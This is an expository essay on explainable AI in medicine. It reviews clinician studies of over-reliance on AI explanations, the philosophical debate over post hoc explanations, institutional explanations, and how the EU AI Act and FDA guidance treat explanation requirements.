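In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten Italian clinicians reviewed predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were, yet they agreed with 86 per cent of all the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72 per cent of the wrong ones.

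The clinicians seem to have accepted wrong predictions blindly, but their agreement could have other causes. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and another doctor could reasonably disagree with that decision. The correct predictions also came first, which gave the clinicians time to gain confidence in the system. Nobody saw predictions without explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations caused the agreement.

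Written explanations appear especially persuasive. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays, some without an explanation and others with text, a heat map or both. Text explanations led them to rely too heavily on the AI.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues found that the effect of an explanation depends on the reader's expertise. They tested 623 lay people, who judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians, who listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), every kind of explanation made the lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanatory text from a language model raised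 their confidence even when the AI was wrong, and they often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones.

The physicians resisted wrong advice better and did best with the prediction alone, though not significantly better than with a prediction and written reasons, according to Digital Health Insights. But with written reasons, the physicians' confidence more closely matched whether they were correct. This could matter in practice because a doctor who is rightly unsure can order another test, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure.

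### How strong the evidence is

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because they rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk.

Among studies that measured each outcome directly, 76 per cent found that explanations helped clinicians understand the AI, 73 per cent that they increased trust, and 68 per cent that they improved decisions. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect against wrong predictions. Two found that they do, and two found harm.

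The 68 per cent figure is too high because the review counts the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent as a positive result, although nearly all of that rise came from the AI's output rather than the explanations. Any other study that compared explained AI with no AI would have the same problem.

The more rigorous studies are less encouraging. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations and were most accurate with the simplest version. In another, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while treating real patients, and did not change their diagnoses. They saw the prediction and the map together, so the result is evidence against both. A third, weaker study in real clinics reported a significant improvement across three centres.

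Explanations that use examples or medical concepts look more promising in the review, but the evidence for them is also thin. The largest study of examples randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or another kind of heat map. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts. A doctor may also like an explanation, or believe they understand it, without making better decisions. In one study with a low risk of bias, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an explanation.

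None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over a long period, and outcomes for patients were almost entirely missing.

### Persuasion, checking and workload

These results may be mixed because an explanation works as an argument for the AI's answer. A heat map or a list of reasons normally supports whatever the model predicted, so it can make a wrong answer seem better founded. In a study of six clinicians that Ud Din and colleagues describe, explanations based on concepts and typical images raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. This persuasion can be harmful because readers generally can't tell which explanations are faithful to the model.

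A second possibility is that checking takes too long. Suppose the sepsis alarm is wrong about one patient in 20 and a nurse needs three minutes to check each output. The nurse then spends an hour checking for every error found, and on a busy ward may reasonably stop. An explanation that cuts each check to one minute reduces the hour to 20 minutes.

Explanations differ greatly in whether clinicians can check them against the patient. An annotation on a CT scan shows a radiologist where to look, and the radiologist can see whether there is blood at that spot. This can be useful even if the annotation reveals little about how the model reached its answer. Clinicians can't check a chart that gives fever a share of 0.40, because nothing about the patient could confirm or refute the number. This difference may partly explain why annotations worked in the brain-scan study while saliency maps did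 little for the neurosurgeons, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

Even good annotations take time to verify. Yesil reports that correct, annotated advice shortened scan reading by an average of 1.8 seconds, which was not significant. Doctors may also fail to check bad advice more carefully. An eye-tracking study cited by Ud Din and colleagues found that physicians looked no longer at explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

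Explanations also add to clinicians' workload. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions using a conversational AI that gave explanations in four formats. Decision trees required the least mental effort, flowcharts took the longest, and the doctors trusted highlighted text most. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, and it was only slightly higher with the more reliable AI (97.5 per cent) than with the less reliable one (95.5 per cent). Because accuracy was already so high, a better format could have improved it only slightly.

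### Making clinicians think first

If explanations persuade people too easily, one remedy is cognitive forcing, which requires people to think before they accept an AI's answer. The simplest technique is to make doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues' results support this, since participants relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view.

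However, Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that doctors were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first than when they decided first. The professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* also decided first, and their main problem was relying too little on the AI. A doctor who has committed to a diagnosis has a reason to defend it, whether or not the AI's conflicting answer is right.

Deciding first therefore probably reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how often the AI is right. An alarm that is right for about 80 patients in 100 gives four correct outputs for every wrong one. If deciding first makes nurses reject an extra 5 per cent of the correct outputs, it must also make them reject an extra 20 per cent of the wrong ones to break even. If the alarm is right half the time, an extra 5 per cent is enough. The break-even point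 also changes if a missed case of sepsis is much worse than a false alarm.

Other techniques keep the AI's help but present it so that clinicians have to make a comparison. Ud Din and colleagues describe a "judicial" design in which ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In a "frictional" design, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map over the image, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. These were the two studies in the review that found a protective effect against wrong predictions. Both designs are worth testing in larger trials, because with so few clinicians a couple of unusual readers could account for the result.

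### Showing how the AI did on similar patients

To decide whether to follow an AI, a doctor may only need to know how often it is right about similar patients, not how it works. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment with 272 people that tested five ways of telling users how well an AI performs. People made better decisions when they were told how the AI had performed on similar past cases, and this information was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy, which is the usual practice, did not improve their decisions.

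Overall accuracy is of little use to a clinician judging a particular patient. Suppose the sepsis alarm was correct for 92 per cent of all past patients, but for only 6 of the 10 who had recently taken paracetamol, which can hide a fever. If a nurse's patient has taken paracetamol and the alarm is silent, the nurse can see from the second figure that the silence is less reliable than usual. A Shapley explanation would correctly show that the absence of fever lowered the score, but the nurse would still have to work out that the thermometer reading might be misleading.

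An attached explainer retrieves similar earlier cases and shows how the alarm responded to them. To calculate how often the alarm was right, the hospital must also know what happened to those patients afterwards. The calculation does not require the alarm's formula or an explanation of how it works.

Participants in the study made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI any better. Gurney and colleagues infer that people learn when to rely on a system more from seeing its results than from explanations. This is plausible, but all five options described performance, so the study did not compare reliability figures with heat maps or feature attributions.

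Reliability figures depend on which patients are counted as similar. A hospital that had not thought to record paracetamol would have grouped these patients with everyone else. Narrow groups are also small, which makes their figures imprecise. With 6 of 10 outputs correct, the alarm's true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent.

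## Whether medicine should rely on post hoc explanations

Regulators could require every black-box model in medicine to come with an explanation, or they could require only evidence that the model works. In 2021, three groups of researchers argued against relying on explanations. Others have since defended them, while accepting that many are only approximate.

### Ersatz understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) wrote *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* in response to lawmakers who had begun to favour mandatory explanations. Their main argument has four steps.

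1. A post hoc method fits a second function to the black box's outputs, while the black box continues to make the decisions.
2. The reasons that this function supplies are therefore not necessarily the actual reasons for an output.
3. Users who receive them are likely to think they understand the model better when they do not. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding".
4. Requiring such explanations is therefore unlikely to give patients and doctors the trust and accountability that lawmakers want.

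The third step needs more support than the second provides. Reasons that are "not necessarily" the actual ones may still be right, and sometimes people can check whether they are. The rule "alarm if fever and low blood pressure" could come from a surrogate, and eight queries would confirm that it matches the sepsis alarm for every possible patient. A nurse who knew this would correctly understand which patients set off the alarm. The argument is stronger for large models, because nobody can check the explanation against every case, and a nurse at the bedside can't check it at all.

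Babic and colleagues also object that explanations are not robust, because changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. Some changes in explanation are legitimate. In the sepsis alarm, fever matters more when blood pressure is low, so a faithful explanation should change when a patient's blood pressure falls from normal to low. But if two runs on the same patient data produce different explanations, the difference is a fault in the explainer.

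Their third objection concerns accountability. After a mistake, an approximate explanation may mislead investigators, and a modern system may chain several black boxes, each needing its own partial explanation. These are good reasons not to treat an explanation as a finding. But investigators have more time than a nurse, and they can test an explanation by rerunning the case with altered inputs.

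A legal requirement could also keep accurate models off the market if they are hard to approximate. Babic and colleagues expect little loss where simple models perform about as well as complex ones, but a greater loss in image recognition and genetics. They prefer clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. Most AI devices had reached the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and can usually do so without a trial.

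They also suggest letting users see the model's output for altered inputs. A doctor who enters a normal blood pressure and sees the alarm stop has produced a counterfactual explanation by hand. The output comes from the black box itself, so no approximation can distort it. Their objection is therefore weaker against explanations that report the model's own outputs than against surrogates.

For some decisions, Babic and colleagues want an interpretable model from the start, even if it is less accurate. Their example is a system that predicts kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. Fairness requires that people be able to know the rules in advance, and a later approximation of the rules doesn't let them do that.

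### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to achieve their goals when doctors use them for decisions about individual patients. They recommend validating the system thoroughly across diverse populations instead. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View, according to which a clinician is justified in using a system's output if the system has met the standards that medicine applies to drugs and devices.

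One argument for this view concerns what Ghassemi and colleagues call the interpretability gap. A heat map of a lung image shows which region mattered to the model, but not what about that region mattered. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume that the model used the features the doctor would have looked for.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) reply in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* that this problem mostly affects images. Unlike a single pixel, a glucose level in a hospital record has a clear meaning by itself, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. This only partly solves the problem, because a doctor who learns that glucose mattered still may not know whether a higher value would raise or lower the predicted risk.

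The other main argument is that trials should be enough to justify using a model, as they are for a drug. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* points out that doctors used general anaesthesia for many years without knowing exactly how it causes unconsciousness, and that they routinely prescribe common antidepressants whose precise mechanism is unknown.

Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is misleading because medicine requires more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only trained specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control. The comparison is also difficult in practice because drug trials measure what happens to patients, while tests of a model often measure only whether its predictions are correct. A black box that reached the market without a trial has not met the standard that makes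 a drug acceptable.

Cinà and colleagues point out that validation and explanation are compatible. They add that explanations prevent wasted trials, because developers discard most models before testing once explanations show them to be clinically implausible. They give no figures, but the COVID-19 X-ray models show why such screening would be useful. Ghassemi and colleagues themselves accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour. The disagreement is mainly about showing a doctor an explanation of one patient's result.

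### Reliability without transparency

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) makes a more basic objection to explainers. Suppose a developer builds a program *P* to show how a black box *A* reaches its results. The user sees a heat map or a decision tree, but needs some reason to believe that it represents *A* correctly. If *P* is also opaque, the user must now trust a second black box. Another program to explain *P* would raise the same problem.

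This regress stops if people can check what *P* produces without understanding how *P* works. GPT-6 Astra is far more opaque than the stroke models it audited, but a program could compare its formulas with the models' outputs. The objection therefore applies to unchecked explanations, and to claims about a model's internal process that comparing outputs can't settle.

Durán and Jongsma's alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is right most of the time. They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

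- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model;
- the record of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgement of experts.

They then add transparency as a further sign and call it necessary but not sufficient for reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that this seems to conflict with the paper's main claim that trust does not require transparency.

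Véliz and colleagues also warn that a reliable model can become unreliable. In their example, a model learns that patients from a postcode with a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model may still overestimate how serious these patients' cancers are, and some may have unnecessary surgery. Doctors would struggle to notice, because a patient who recovers after needless surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal the overtreatment. With an explanation that correctly identified the postcode as a factor, the hospital could at least have known what to re-examine when the factory closed.

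Doctors can disagree about how to act on a reliable prediction. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to prevent the infection, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction and put safety first, but they disagree about which risk to accept.

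### Functional understanding

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations do not replicate a black box's reasoning. They argue that these explanations can still give users functional understanding, improve the accuracy of doctors working with AI, and help doctors justify their decisions.

Functional understanding means knowing how a model's outputs respond to its inputs, but not necessarily how the model calculates them. Someone who knows that the sepsis alarm requires fever and low blood pressure can predict its output for any patient. A nurse who knows this and finds that the blood pressure cuff was loose can tell that the alarm may have been false and repeat the measurement. If the explanation had wrongly named age as the reason, the nurse would have had no cause to check the cuff.

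Not every explanation provides this kind of understanding. Rules and counterfactuals directly describe what the model does under stated conditions, but Shapley shares do not, and Bilodeau and colleagues found them close to useless for predicting the effect of changing an input. Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations in general, but their defence is more convincing for rules and counterfactuals than for Shapley shares.

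Their evidence for functional understanding is a 2021 experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. The participants were online workers, not clinicians, and the tasks were to predict reoffending and types of forest cover. Many explanations did not help with the forest task, which people knew little about. Doctors might do better because they know their subject, but the experiment did not test that.

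Some of the evidence on both sides comes from outside medicine. Hatherley and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the participants in that study were solving mazes with an AI's help. As evidence that explanations can improve accuracy, they cite Senoner and colleagues, who did test radiologists, but other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. On the critics' side, the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite for explanations making teams perform worse tested fraud analysts.

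Hatherley and colleagues also reject the idea that the black-box problem has a single solution. They adopt the philosopher Maya Krishnan's distinction between justifying the use of an output, detecting discrimination, and resolving disagreements between a doctor and a model. An explanation can help with a disagreement if it shows that the model used a reading the doctor knows to be wrong. If the doctor and the model used the same facts but weighed them differently, the explanation does not show which is right.

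### The comparison with human explanations

People often misreport how they reached a judgement, and their explanations can be biased or make others overconfident. Hatherley and colleagues point out that medicine relies on experts' explanations anyway, and they see no reason to hold post hoc explanations to a higher standard.

Nobody expects a radiologist to explain a diagnosis by describing the activity of individual neurons. Failing to describe the literal process behind a decision is therefore not enough reason to reject a post hoc explanation of a model. But this does not show that the model's explanation deserves as much trust as the radiologist's.

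A doctor who gives a reason can usually respond when it turns out to be false. For example, a surgeon who recommends an operation because of a scan will normally reconsider if a nurse points out that the scan belongs to another patient. But if a Shapley chart wrongly shows age as the reason for a sepsis alarm, correcting the chart does not change the alarm. Doctors also have training, licences and colleagues who review their work, while a faulty explainer can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

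Models have an advantage too, because people can test them more thoroughly. A hospital can rerun the sepsis alarm with only the patient's age changed, which it can't do with a doctor's judgement. It is reasonable to demand more evidence for a model's explanation because that evidence is much easier to get.

Durán and Jongsma use the same comparison to support the opposite policy. They argue that demanding full technical transparency from AI may be excessive, since medicine accepts after-the-fact explanations from people. The weakness of human explanations doesn't by itself settle whether hospitals should provide imperfect explanations of models or none.

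### Alice's chemotherapy

Explaining a model's output means showing why the model produced it, whereas justifying a decision means giving reasons to think it is right. Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish the two using the case of Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live. She wants to survive until her granddaughter's birth in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option, but an algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. Bob can't explain the recommendation, but he follows it because he knows that the algorithm's recommendations lead to better outcomes on average than doctors' unaided judgement.

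The algorithm is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, which are calculated by multiplying time alive by a score for quality of life. Suppose that palliative care would give Alice four months at a quality of 0.8, and chemotherapy would give her seven months at 0.4. The algorithm would correctly calculate that palliative care scores higher, at 3.2 quality-adjusted months to 2.8, but this would be the wrong answer for Alice because she would die before the birth.

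Muralidharan and colleagues argue as follows.

1. A medical decision ought to fit the patient's values, because the same treatment can benefit one person and not another.
2. The patient should also be able to see why it fits. A doctor who has known a patient for 30 years might choose correctly and say "trust me", but would still be taking over a decision that belongs to the patient.
3. Transparency shows how the algorithm's output depends on its inputs. It does not show whether the recommendation fits the patient's values.
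4. Transparency is therefore neither necessary for a justified decision nor always sufficient for one.

Alice's case supports the claim that transparency may not be enough. Bob could tell her several true things about the algorithm and her treatment, but only some would help her choose.

| What Bob could tell Alice | What she would learn |
|---|---|
| The spread of the cancer and her weight loss contributed most to the output. | Why the algorithm recommended palliative care |
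| The algorithm's advice leads to better outcomes on average than doctors' judgement. | How far to trust it in general |
| She can expect four months with palliative care, or seven harder months with chemotherapy. | Whether she is likely to be alive for the birth |

A readable model that estimated survival and quality of life separately would supply the last row, so transparency can sometimes help a great deal. But Muralidharan and colleagues point out that a black box may recommend the treatment with the most quality-adjusted life-years without calculating them. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a model could not include Alice's expected survival, because the model never estimated it.

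They use another patient, Hal, to argue that an explanation can even do harm. Hal has no event to wait for, and palliative care suits him. LIME shows that the algorithm recommended it largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. Hal might reject good advice because the reason for it seems absurd.

Muralidharan and colleagues propose a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI. A second program, perhaps a language model, would generate reasons that could support the algorithm's recommendation, whether or not the algorithm had used them. Bob would check the medical facts, and Alice would compare the reasons with her values. If one of the reasons was that chemotherapy would add only six months and moderately reduce her comfort, Alice could answer that she wanted those six months.

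This would make a good start to a conversation, but a program that looks for reasons to support every recommendation will also find them for wrong ones, and written reasons can be persuasive. Hatherley and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a manager who rejects an improvement, citing a lack of money, but really fears losing influence. The lack of money may be a good justification, but the manager would still refuse if money became available. In the same way, a justification the algorithm did not use can't show when its recommendation would change.

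The badminton explanation is also more relevant than Muralidharan and colleagues allow. If Hal and his doctor have enough independent reasons for palliative care, they can ignore how the algorithm reached its answer, but then its recommendation adds little. If they rely on the recommendation as evidence, it matters that it came from a doubtful correlation. A patient may therefore need both an explanation to judge how much weight the output deserves and a justification to judge whether the treatment is right.

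Holm starts from the same ideal of shared decision-making but views explanations more favourably. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. Holm argues that the doctor can't discuss this properly without knowing why the system ranked it above the alternatives. Durán and Jongsma would answer that the doctor needs to explain the treatments, not the algorithm, and that the system should offer a ranked list with risks and side effects. Such a list would give the patient a real choice, but if the system alone recommended the operation, the patient could still reasonably ask what the recommendation was based on.

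### Institutional explanations

Doctors may also need to know who built a model, for which patients, what choices went into it, what evidence shows that it works in practice, and how it will be checked later in case it stops working. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call this an institutional explanation. They argue that without it, neither an accuracy score nor a post hoc explanation means much to a doctor.

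In one example, a neural network predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it. Doctors found this implausible because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the prediction was accurate because hospitals treated patients with asthma more quickly and intensively. Theunissen and Browning argue that a post hoc explanation would only have named asthma as an important factor. Doctors needed to know that the model predicted outcomes under the usual care for each kind of patient.

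They are right that a feature score could not have supplied this information. But the score could have led someone to ask the question. That would have mattered if a hospital had planned to send low-risk patients home, because patients with asthma would have lost the care that made their risk low.

An institutional explanation can also reveal problems that an explainer of single outputs would miss. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90 per cent accurate on good images. In clinics, where many images were blurred or badly lit, it performed far worse and became a burden to nurses. A heat map of a successful prediction would not have revealed these problems.

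The information has to be kept up to date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an Epic algorithm to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had independently tested it for that purpose. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when hospitals had few alternatives, but not eight months later, when the disease and the patients had changed. They want institutions to say in advance when they will audit a system again.

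They also describe a real patient whose situation resembled Alice's. After gruelling chemotherapy, she heard that a model predicted a lower chance of recurrence if she had another round. The staff pressed her to accept, but could not tell her how developers had trained the model, which cancers it handled best or when anyone had last evaluated it. Those facts would have helped her judge the prediction, though she would still have had to decide whether the benefit was worth more chemotherapy.

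An institutional explanation is only as trustworthy as its evidence, and a vendor has an interest in making its product look reliable. Hospitals therefore need independent tests as well as the vendor's account.

### Legal requirements in the EU and the United States

Article 86 of the EU AI Act (2024), *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives some people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses an AI system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision". According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies even when a human was involved in the decision.

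The right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. It does not cover most diagnostic software, which is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. The right would probably cover a public authority's model for allocating dialysis machines, but not an ordinary sepsis alarm on a hospital ward.

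Articles 13 and 14 of the Act set broader duties for high-risk systems, including medical devices. Developers must make a system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and watch for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general starting date did not change. The date for medical devices comes from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

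| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Right to explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency and oversight duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency and oversight duties for AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

On these dates, the right to explanation is already in force. However, the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so an organisation might argue that it owes nobody an explanation until that rule applies in December 2027.

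A post hoc explanation alone would probably not satisfy Article 86 of the EU AI Act. A Shapley chart describes a model's output, while the Article requires an explanation of the whole decision, including the AI's role in it. A patient who was denied dialysis would need to know whether a doctor reviewed the score and what other factors affected the decision. The chart could help describe the main elements of the decision if it accurately reflected the model and the patient could understand it. It could also help a hospital interpret outputs under Article 13, but the Act does not prescribe a method of explanation or a minimum fidelity.

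In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out these criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

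The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026, and the current version of its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January. Frier Levitt, a law firm, reports that the FDA recommends stating the software's intended use, patient population and required inputs, and explaining in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should give professionals relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown.

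Much of this resembles an institutional explanation. A Shapley chart would not be enough, because it would not describe the patient population or the validation. A tested surrogate rule could help a doctor review a particular recommendation, but the developer would still have to provide the rest of the information.

The fourth criterion would be particularly hard for a sepsis alarm to meet. The National Law Review reports that the FDA now considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. A nurse who has to act within minutes may have no time to review the basis for an alarm, even if the explanation is accurate.

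Software that fails a criterion loses the exemption but is not banned. Its maker has to meet the rules for medical devices, and the FDA has already cleared many black-box models under those rules. Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion whatever explanation it provides, so adding a heat map to a chest X-ray model would not exempt it.
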